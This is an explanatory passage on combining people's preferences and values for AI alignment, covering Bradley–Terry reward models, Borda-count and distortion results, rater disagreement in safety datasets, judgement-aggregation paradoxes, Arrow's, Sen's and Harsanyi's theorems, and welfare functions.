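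Next, raters choose between outputs that the developer has decided to show side by side. In a plain comparison, a rater who finds both outputs unacceptable still has to pick one. The data therefore rank the outputs without showing which ones are acceptable. They also don't record whether a choice was close.

The developer then fits a single score r to all the outputs, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

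P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the best fit puts A about 0.41 above B. The gap is the same whether every rater is unsure and picks A six times out of ten, or 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that this kind of fitting suits people who are all estimating one true quality with some error. When people have different values, it treats their disagreement as noise.

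Finally, the developer trains the model to maximise the scores of its outputs minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the earlier model gave A and B equally often. With λ = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, the same as the raters' split. With λ = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. Whoever sets λ therefore also decides how often the model gives the minority's preferred answer.

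### A vote that nobody announced

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the fitted score does when raters disagree. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a score that can take any value for each output. The score then ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, which is the average chance that an output wins a comparison:

Borda count of A = average of p(A, X) over all other outputs X

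Here p(A, X) is the share of comparisons with X that A wins. The Borda count is an old voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked lower. Adding up these points produces the same order.

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, which average to a count of 0.7. B gets the highest count even though 60% of raters rank A first.

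Without C, A would have won. Everyone ranks C just below B, so C could be a slightly worse copy of B. Adding a near-duplicate to the comparisons can therefore change which answer the model learns to give. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reweighting the comparisons can protect the ranking against such copies.

Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. In the example, A's supporters can make A win if slightly more than a third of them pretend to prefer C to B.

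### When some people care more

Suppose now that 60% of raters prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B to A by 10 units. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. The average difference in utility is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

so B is better by an average of 3.4 units. This calculation assumes that a unit means the same for every rater, which many economists and philosophers dispute.

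Even with that assumption, the comparisons don't reveal the numbers. If the 40% preferred B by only 1.2 units, A would be better on average, yet every rater would have made the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are. They also don't think the average is always the right target. Using it would help the poorer students in the grant example, but they warn that deferring to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

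This problem is smaller when raters are inconsistent, because people tend to waver when two answers seem nearly equal and to choose reliably when one seems much better. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, someone who prefers A by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 10 picks B almost every time. When 60% of raters are in the first group and 40% in the second, A wins only 44% of the comparisons, and the score favours B, in line with average utility. But very strong preferences still count for too little, because a rater can't pick an answer more than 100% of the time. When 80% of raters prefer A, it wins 58% of the comparisons, although B is still better by an average of 1.2 units.

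Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the trained policy achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β sets how consistently people choose. At β = 5, someone choosing between options with utilities of 0 and 1 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

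If each user makes only one comparison, every method has some distortion. Suppose 20% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At β = 5, every comparison comes out almost even, so the special answer can't be identified from the data, although its average utility is 0.2 and that of each other answer is 0.08. With many answers to choose from, a method will probably pick one of the others and lose a factor of 2.5 in average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that this is about the best guarantee possible at β = 5, and that the unavoidable loss factor grows roughly as β/2.

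RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If training can move the model any distance from its earlier behaviour, the distortion at β = 5 could be as high as 6.4. The worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β if training has to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

This happens when raters mostly see an answer that the model can hardly ever give. Suppose 97% of users value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 3% value B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all comparisons are between C and one of the other two. At β = 5, A wins 3.2% of its comparisons with C and B wins 3.6%, so B gets a higher score than A. If the earlier model almost never gave C and the new one has to stay close to it, training pushes the new model towards B, even though B's average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19.

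An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this failure. It looks for a policy whose outputs, on average, win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable factor, regardless of which pairs the raters saw most often.

These are worst cases constructed for a proof, so we can't infer from them how far today's chatbots fall short. They also use average utility as the goal, which again requires one person's units to match another's. The problem also applies to evaluation. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers, ranked language models with the same kind of fit, so its top model may not have been the one that served users best on average.

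### Voting requirements that the score breaks

Ge and colleagues checked whether the usual way of fitting a score meets two requirements from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* means that if every rater prefers A to B, the result must rank A above B. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the scoring model can express it, the result must be that ranking. The usual method fails the second requirement in the example with a near-copy of B, because majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but the fitted score puts B first.

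Breaking Pareto optimality is more surprising, because every standard voting method satisfies it, including the Borda count. But a reward model can't set each answer's score independently. It has to calculate scores from the answers' features, so that it can also score answers nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues study models that take a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that the usual fitting methods can then rank B above A even when every rater prefers A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in the proof, the two answers have almost identical features, and the best-fitting weights put them in the wrong order. The proof doesn't show how often real reward models override unanimous preferences.

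Ge and colleagues designed a replacement that meets both requirements. It keeps every unanimous preference and otherwise favours the answers that majorities prefer over the most alternatives, as far as a weighted sum allows. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm, suitable for synthetic and real preference data, that breaks the requirements less often than the standard fit.

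However, majority consistency is not always desirable. In the Pell Grant example, following the majority harms the poorer students. Impossibility theorems also rule out meeting every attractive requirement at once, so someone has to choose which ones to meet.

### How much raters disagree

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected the safety ratings in *DICES Dataset* in a way that keeps disagreement visible. 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers planned to recruit equal numbers of raters from 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Raters answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of policy.

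Most such datasets use three to five raters per conversation. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of a majority for "unsafe", so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. With 104 raters, the number left after quality checks, the chance is below 2%.

The quality checks also required judgement. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Experts had rated more than 40% of the conversations as benign, so someone who labelled everything unsafe was probably careless. But a few people have very strict standards, and removing them would make the remaining raters look more united than the public is.

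In a study by Aroyo and colleagues, the group with the highest internal agreement depended on the measure. Inter-rater reliability, which allows for agreement by chance, was significantly higher among Latino raters than among other groups. But the share of raters who chose the most popular answer was significantly higher among white raters and significantly lower among multiracial raters. A developer who trusts the labels of the most "reliable" group would choose a different group depending on the measure, and high agreement within a group doesn't make its standard correct.

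Experts disagree too. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked 23 specialists to rate the importance of 48 principles for educational AI on a scale from 1 to 9. A principle counted as agreed if at least 70% rated it 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. The specialists agreed on 29 principles but not on the other 19, which included all four about emotions and the senses. Only 47.8% gave an 8 or 9 to attending to learners' emotional well-being. In a later round with 17 specialists, one wanted AI to give emotional support directly, eight wanted it to recognise stress and refer the learner to a person, and eight thought both had a place. After the specialists saw the group's results, 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same.

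Autenrieth then had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, choose between pairs of teaching scenarios 102,960 times. Its choices were highly consistent, even on questions that divided the specialists. On those questions, it favoured emotional responsiveness. The specialists rated principles while the model chose between scenarios, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, such consistent choices amount to a position on a disputed question, whether or not anyone at OpenAI decided on it.

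### Learning what a value means and how much it weighs

Two people can disagree because they weigh the same values differently. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn those weights separately from what the values mean. In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower highway that uses less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, and takes the highway. A driver who agrees with all of these scores but gives efficiency more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability takes the city route.

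The learning has two stages:

1. For one value at a time, people who understand it compare two courses of events and indicate how much better one of them promotes that value. A neural network learns a reward function that reproduces these graded comparisons. The size of each difference matters, because the weights will later trade one value against another.
2. With the meanings fixed, the algorithm takes a record of one agent's behaviour. It searches for the weights that would make a simulated agent take each action, in each state, about as often as the real one.

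Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulations. In the first, firefighters deal with a fire in a high-rise building. Their values are professionalism, which favours safe practice, and proximity, which favours saving lives even at great risk. After 10,000 graded comparisons for each value, the learned meanings gave the right preference between two courses of action more than 98% of the time. The algorithm recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave to the two values to within about 0.002. Using both the learned meanings and the learned weights, it predicted the firefighters' preferences more than 99% of the time.

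The second test used part of Shanghai's road network, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The algorithm learned the meanings of the values almost perfectly and reproduced the drivers' choices of route, but it got some of the weights wrong. For one driver who gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on faster roads also tended to use less fuel, so different weights led to the same routes. The error wouldn't matter for a navigation system on the same roads, but it could if a new road were fast and wasted fuel, or if a city used the weights as evidence that its drivers cared about the environment.

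Both tests were easier than real life. The simulated agents did follow a weighted sum of the values, and the algorithm had access to their full policies, not just a sample of their behaviour. People may have strict priorities, which a weighted sum can't express.

The largest assumption is that everyone in the group means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, since one person might take fairness at work to mean balanced give and take, and another might take it to mean equal workloads. If experts define fairness as equal workloads, the algorithm will record the first person as caring less about fairness, when the two people actually disagree about what fairness means.

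### Keeping the disagreement in view

A developer can also train a model that shows where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or instructions, affects the judgement. In the version that gives each answer a mean and a variance, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The lower figure shows that the method detected the conflict without any data on which instructions each rater had followed.

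Someone must still decide which part of the range of scores to act on. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their scores. In another version of the method, this cut the share of jailbreaks where the model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making it less accurate about helpfulness. The rule works well when low scores represent danger, but it also lets a small group block any answer it strongly dislikes, including accurate information about contraception or religion. Using the average instead would often let the majority override a group with a serious objection.

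A separate model for each group would allow each group its own standard. This is often impossible because, as Gölz and colleagues note, the data usually do not record who the raters are, and each rater may supply only one comparison. Aroyo and colleagues did record who their raters were, but they had only 104 people in 12 groups, an average of fewer than nine per group. Their plan also had no category for multiracial people, who turned out to be 13 of the 104. A developer has to decide which differences between people justify a separate model, and which model to use when an answer affects someone other than the user. If a user asks for a joke about another ethnic group, the user's own group might find it acceptable while the people it mocks do not.

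Another option is to choose a jury. The developer decides how many raters of each kind should judge a type of question, and uses their verdict instead of the average of whoever signed up. Suppose a kind of insult is unacceptable to 80% of the people it targets and to 20% of everyone else. A jury of 12 with two members from the targeted group would cast 3.6 votes against the insult on average, and a jury with eight would cast 7.2. Under a simple majority rule, the first jury would usually allow the insult and the second would usually reject it. If a third of the votes were enough to reject it, the first jury would be about as likely to reject it as to allow it. A jury makes these choices easy to see and challenge, but whoever sets its membership and voting rule, whether a company, a written constitution or the public, largely determines what counts as acceptable.

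## Combining several people's judgements of acceptability

A jury's verdict depends on its voting rule as well as its members. A rule that combines several people's judgements into one is called an *aggregation rule*. The simplest judgement it can combine is a yes or no to each outcome.

### Counting who accepts what

Suppose a delivery robot can reach an office by any of three streets. Ann accepts streets 1 and 2, Ben accepts 2 and 3, and Cal accepts 1 and 3, so two of the three people accept each street. *Unanimity*, which permits only what everybody accepts, rules out all three streets. *Majority rule* permits all three. *Approval voting* selects whatever the most people accept, which here is a three-way tie.

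Unanimity protects people from the options they reject, but if someone objects to each option, the default still happens. If the robot hasn't started work, it stays off and the office gets no parcels. If it already runs along street 1 and changing its route requires the residents' unanimous agreement, it stays there even though Ben objects. In both cases, nobody voted for the default. A resident who likes the default can keep it by rejecting everything else. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, expect that most groups that could act only on significant agreement would get nothing done and would be in "a state of suspended animation". Unanimity makes the most sense where doing nothing is safe, which isn't true of a car on a motorway.

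The case for majority rule is strong when one question has two possible answers. Kenneth May proved in 1952, as List and Pettit describe in a companion paper, that majority voting is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, counts everyone equally, treats the two answers alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But "acceptable" and "unacceptable" may not deserve equal treatment. If wrongly permitting an outcome is much worse than wrongly forbidding it, a group has good reason to require a two-thirds vote to permit it and give up May's condition that the two answers be treated alike.

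Approval voting usually picks an option, even if most people reject it. If seven residents vote on three streets, which get three, two and two acceptances, approval voting picks the first street, though four residents find it unacceptable. Majority rule permits none of the streets, so the default applies again.

Now suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal also agree that one of the three streets should stay free of robots. Each of their lists respects this. But a separate majority vote on each street would open all three to robots, which none of them would accept.

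### Reasons and verdicts

A group can also contradict itself about a single outcome. Suppose the three residents must decide whether the robot may use a footpath beside a school. They agree that this is acceptable if and only if the risk is low and the benefit is sufficient.

| | The risk is low | The benefit is sufficient | The plan is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
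| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident's votes are consistent, but a majority affirms each condition and a majority rejects the plan that satisfies both. The robot will use the footpath if the developer builds the specification from the votes on the conditions, but not if the developer builds it from the votes on the plan.

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit give the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds that both conditions hold, one finds only a valid contract, and one finds only a breach. The defendant wins if the court votes directly on liability but loses if it votes on each condition separately, because two of the three judges accept each condition and only one accepts both.

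A group that votes separately on three conditions can approve something that every member rejects. In another of their examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different condition, so every condition passes two to one, yet all three oppose the sacrifice.

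There is still a good reason to vote on some conditions separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With three jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. This supports voting on how often the robot would hit someone, which has a correct answer. It gives much less support for voting on whether that rate is "low", because that depends on how much risk people should accept. If the residents separated the two questions, they would at least know which one divides them.

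### The general result and the ways out

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. The group's judgements should be *complete*, so that it accepts each proposition or its negation, *consistent*, so that it never accepts both, and *deductively closed*, so that it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. No procedure guarantees all this while also meeting three conditions:

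- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for any combination of individual judgements that are themselves complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which judgements.
- *Systematicity*: the group's view of a proposition depends only on what its members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A group that wants consistent judgements therefore has to give something up.

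A group can give up universal domain and hope that its members' views fall within a narrower range. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) avoids the paradox with a condition called unidimensional alignment. The members must be able to stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority about everything, so the majority is as consistent as that person. Ann, Ben and Cal can't form such a line. Only Ann accepts the plan, so she must stand at one end, but then the person next to her rejects a condition that she and the person at the other end both accept. Discussion might bring people's views into this kind of alignment, though nobody can guarantee it.

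Giving up anonymity allows one person to decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict and subject to appeal. List and Pettit think many companies work roughly like this, with directors who keep the company's positions consistent and shareholders who can revolt.

If the group gives up systematicity, it can vote on the conditions and derive the verdict from them. But people can disagree about which propositions should come first. Someone certain that robots don't belong beside schools may reason backwards that the risk can't be low. This method can also overrule a unanimous verdict, as the electrocution example shows.

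A group can instead give up completeness by requiring more than a simple majority. If there are k propositions, counting each one and its negation as one, the group accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For the footpath, k is 3, so acceptance requires more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, and there are at most three of these, so at least one member accepts all of them. That member's judgements are consistent, so the group's are too. But the group may have no view. Every majority in the residents' table is exactly two thirds, which isn't enough, so the group accepts nothing and the default determines whether the robot uses the footpath.

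The propositions can come up at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January for lower taxes and in June for more defence spending. In September they must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and their earlier votes may commit them to cuts that most of them oppose. A company that adopts rules for an agent one at a time can end up in the same position.

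### Rankings and rights

People can give more information by ranking the outcomes, but majority votes between pairs of outcomes may then fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one person ranks three plans in the order A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. C wins if the group votes first on A against B and then puts the winner against C, but A wins if the group starts with B against C.

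Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. He proved that, with at least three alternatives and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure handles every combination of individual rankings | It can fail when people's views don't fit the assumed pattern |
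| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties | The group may go round in a cycle and have no best option |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too | The group can overrule all its members |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's strict preferences always become the group's | One person decides |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of A and B depends only on how its members order A and B | A change of opinion about C can reverse A and B, as with the Borda count |

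The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes Arrow's own description of his conditions as "value judgments". Choosing which condition to drop is therefore also a value judgement. The entry adds that Arrow, by allowing people to submit only rankings, overlooked grades, which can avoid his impossibility result. A list of acceptable outcomes is a set of grades with two levels. Approval voting can compare A and B by counting who accepts each, whatever anyone thinks of C. But this assumes that "acceptable" means much the same to everyone. If Ann accepts anything short of a disaster and Ben accepts only what he would be happy with, the count gives equal weight to very different judgements.

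In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that no procedure for combining individual rankings can meet a set of four requirements that doesn't include the independence condition. The procedure must handle every combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous strict preferences, and never produce a cycle of strict group preferences. It must also meet a minimal condition of liberty, under which at least two people can each decide the group's preference between at least one pair of alternatives, in either direction.

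Suppose a household robot has time to clean Ann's room, Ben's room or neither. Ann thinks such robots make people lazy and worries more about Ben than about herself, so she ranks "neither" first, then her own room, then Ben's. Ben likes the robot and thinks Ann's room needs it most, so he ranks Ann's room first, then his own, then "neither". If each person decides whether their own room is cleaned, "neither" ranks above "Ann's room" because Ann prefers it, and "Ben's room" ranks above "neither" because Ben prefers it. Both prefer "Ann's room" to "Ben's room", so the combined ranking is a cycle in which every option ranks below another.

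The designer could avoid this by assuming that people have no preferences about each other's rooms, but they often do. Giving up control over one's own room would let the robot clean Ann's room against her wishes. Giving up the Pareto condition would let it clean Ben's room although both would rather it cleaned Ann's, but this seems the smallest loss here because their agreement rests on opinions about what is good for somebody else. If Ann and Ben could make a deal, they might choose Ann's room themselves, but a robot that cleaned it without asking would still be intruding.

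### Adding up utilities

A designer who has utilities, and not just rankings, can add them up. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for doing so. It concerns *lotteries*, which are outcomes with known probabilities, and makes three assumptions. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. The group's preferences satisfy them too. And if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

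W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + c

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from outcome x, aᵢ is that person's weight and c is a constant. If the group must also prefer any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

An agent that maximises expected return already satisfies the second assumption. If it is also to respect unanimous views, it has to use some weighted sum of people's utilities, but the theorem leaves the weights open. Sen and others objected that these utilities only represent preferences among lotteries, so adding them up doesn't necessarily add up wellbeing.

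The assumption that the group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility can conflict with fairness. Suppose two equally sick patients, Ann and Ben, need the only dose of a medicine. A sum with equal weights gives the same score to treating Ann, treating Ben and tossing a coin, although many people think only the coin is fair. A group that strictly prefers the coin has to give up one of the axioms. An agent with this preference will keep tossing unless it takes account of earlier tosses, because even after the coin lands in Ann's favour, it will prefer another toss to treating her.

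The assumption that individuals maximise expected utility is also demanding, because real people often violate its axioms. Harsanyi's setting also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, and disagreement about probabilities causes further problems for an agent that serves several people over time.

A *welfare function* is any formula that scores an outcome for a group from its members' utilities. Three are especially common:

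- utilitarian: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- egalitarian: W = the lowest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ
- Nash: W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

The Nash function comes from the theory of bargaining and needs positive utilities, measured from a chosen zero point. All three can disagree about the same plans:

| Plan | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 40 |
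| B | 12 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 96 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 81 |

The utilitarian function picks A, the Nash function picks B and the egalitarian function picks C.

When outcomes are uncertain, the egalitarian and Nash functions can favour a plan that everyone considers worse. Suppose a coin toss gives one person a utility of 10 and the other 0, while a safe plan gives both 4. Both people prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected utility of 5. An agent that maximises the expected value of the lowest utility chooses the safe plan, because it scores the coin toss at 0 and the safe plan at 4. Maximising the expected product of the utilities leads to the same choice. The designer could tell the agent to maximise the lowest *expected* utility instead. The agent would then toss the coin, but it would no longer be maximising the expected value of any fixed score for outcomes.

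### Comparing one person's utilities with another's

Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten doesn't change any choice that Ben would make, even between lotteries. In the table above, however, it raises the utilitarian scores of the three plans to 40, 92 and 99, which changes the utilitarian choice from A to C. The egalitarian choice changes from C to A, because the lowest utilities are now Ann's. The Nash choice is still B, since every product is ten times larger, but it does depend on where zero lies on each person's scale. Adding 20 to Ben's original utilities, which also leaves his choices unchanged, makes A the Nash choice, with a product of 440.

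Ben's choices therefore can't show which scale is right. A designer might rescale everyone's utilities so that their worst available plan scores 0 and their best scores 1. The utilitarian function then ranks B highest, with about 1.13 against 1 for each of the others. But this rescaling makes the difference between Ben's best and worst plans count exactly as much as the difference between Ann's, which is plainly wrong if Ben stands to lose a leg and Ann stands to lose ten minutes. Measuring utility by what people would pay is instead biased towards the rich, who can pay more for the same benefit.

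Arrow wrote that adding one person's utility to another's seemed to "make no sense". Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* defends such comparisons as legitimate in the theory of voting. Everyday practice gives this view some support. A nurse who treats a broken leg before a grazed knee is comparing two people's suffering, and is right to do so. Facts about pain, injury and need can support a comparison like this. But any common scale also depends on choices that these facts don't determine: whether to compare pleasure, satisfied preferences or needs, and whether someone who is very easily upset should have more influence for that reason.

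### A dial for fairness

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, turn the choice between majorities and outliers into a single number. Their method combines people's *value systems*, which contain judgements about how well actions promote each value and preferences between the values. For each entry, it looks for the compromise x that minimises the distance

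(Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x|^p)^(1/p)

where xᵢ is person i's figure and wᵢ is that person's social influence. The parameter p can be any number from 1 upwards, including infinity, where the formula becomes the largest individual distance.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal think an agent should give safety a weight of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and all have equal influence:

| p | Compromise | Total distance from the three people | Largest distance |
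|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, the median | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, the mean | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Infinity | 0.5, the midpoint of the extremes | 1.1 | 0.4 |

A low p keeps the total disagreement small but leaves Cal far from the result, while a high p brings the result closer to whoever is furthest from it. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, and they treat choosing p as choosing an ethical principle.

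These labels hold only if everyone loses the same amount of utility for each 0.1 of distance, which is another comparison between people. If Cal loses ten times as much as the others, a utilitarian should give Cal ten times the weight, and the compromise at p = 1 moves from 0.2 to 0.9. At p = ∞ extra weight has no effect, because the formula raises each weight to the power 1/p, and the result approaches 1 as p grows. The number of people who want each figure has no effect either. If 10,000 people wanted 0.1 and one wanted 0.9, the compromise would still be 0.5. That one person could also move it to 0.55 by claiming to want 1. At p = 1, nobody in the example can pull the result closer to their own figure by exaggerating.

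Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on survey data from 34 European countries, only to illustrate it. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and measured each country's preference for religiosity by the share of its people who consider religion important. With countries weighted by population, the combined preference is 0.444 at p = 1, which favours permissiveness, and 0.580 at p = ∞, which favours religiosity. The higher figure is the midpoint of Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, so the other 32 countries have no effect on it. The combined judgement of adoption by same-sex couples also changes under both values, from slightly positive to negative. An egalitarian might reasonably object that the most extreme national average is not the same as the worst-off person.

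Someone still has to choose p. Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest that future versions could let each member choose their own p, but a designer would then need a rule for combining those choices.

Averaging different interpretations of the same value can also produce a view that none of the people involved holds. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of two people who both rank security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. If they score gun ownership at 0.8 and −0.8 for security, the mean is 0, and an agent with that value system will put security first while being neutral about guns. Abia and colleagues recommend merging interpretations only where they differ slightly, and note that Lera-Leri and colleagues didn't study the formal properties of their own method.

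*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) allows several agreements instead of a single compromise. Each person states a value system and how far a group agreement may depart from it. The method links people who each find the other's views close enough, moves linked people towards a common position, and drops links when an agreement would exceed someone's tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, Ann and Ben could agree on a safety weight of about 0.15, while Cal would stay at 0.9. In two case studies, the method produced substantially higher individual utilities than existing methods.

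Splitting people into smaller groups unsurprisingly brings some improvement, because a standard set for fewer people can match their judgements more closely. If everybody had their own group, nobody would have to compromise. Separate standards work for personal assistants that can behave differently for each group, but they don't help when one robot must either use a footpath or stay off it.

Its utility formula also contains a judgement about whose concessions matter more. To calculate a person's loss from a change in a score, the formula divides the size of the change by one minus the person's weight for that value, then squares the result. In a travel example, two friends each give a private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the group's score is 4, the first friend's loss is 6.25 and the second's is about 2.04. It is reasonable to assume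 that people mind more about the values they rank highly, but the threefold difference comes from the formula, not from anything the friends reported.

### Should an agent have an exact utility function?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't use exact utility functions. He sets Arrow's theorem aside because an AI system might be able to compare people's preferences. His argument rests on theorems about populations of different sizes, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of these, in simplified form, compares four populations:

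1. Start with a million people who all have a very high welfare of 100.
2. Raise them to 101 and add an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1. Everyone from the first population is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
3. Share welfare equally among the same number of people, at a level of 2. If the added group was large enough, equality makes this at least as good.
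4. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.

The fourth population must therefore be better than the first. But many people think that some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is one of these, it is also at least as good as the fourth, so the ranking is circular.

An exact utility function can't rank outcomes in a circle, so it must violate at least one of these intuitions. Learning the function from people doesn't avoid this, because their answers reflect the same conflicting principles. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a powerful system while there is so much uncertainty and political disagreement about which to accept.

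He proposes giving the system an uncertain objective. In a *partial order*, it can treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two comparisons in the circle must be left undecided, because the others would determine a single undecided one. Alternatively, the system can assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the n principles in a circle, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has a probability of 1/n or more. For the four steps above, that probability is at least 25%.

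A system with an uncertain objective still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could choose the option most likely to be best if that option's lead is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. He also considers doing nothing, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing leaves the default in place, as unanimity did with the streets. Asking a person is better if the person has time and has information the system lacks, but that person faces the same circular problem.

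A system that uses probabilities may still have an exact utility function. If it assigns a probability to each of several utility functions and maximises their weighted average, that average is an exact utility function, with its own rate of exchange between the principles. If it instead prefers whichever of two outcomes is more likely to be better, its preferences can form a cycle. For example, if the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each have a probability of one third, A is probably better than B, B than C, and C than A. Eckersley's uncertain objective avoids both results only with a further rule about when to stop and ask, and someone has to set the margin that rule uses as its threshold.

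The theorem concerns choices between populations of different sizes. A parcel robot will never face such a choice, so it can have an exact utility function without meeting this circle. Eckersley answers that similar conflicts already arise in smaller decisions, such as how a hospital shares out doctors' time, which affects how long people live, how well they live and whether they can have children. He is right that a score for such a system hides choices on which people seriously disagree. That is a good reason to make the system pass some of those choices to a person, but a weaker reason to avoid exact scores where the choices are routine and everyone affected can accept the trade-offs.

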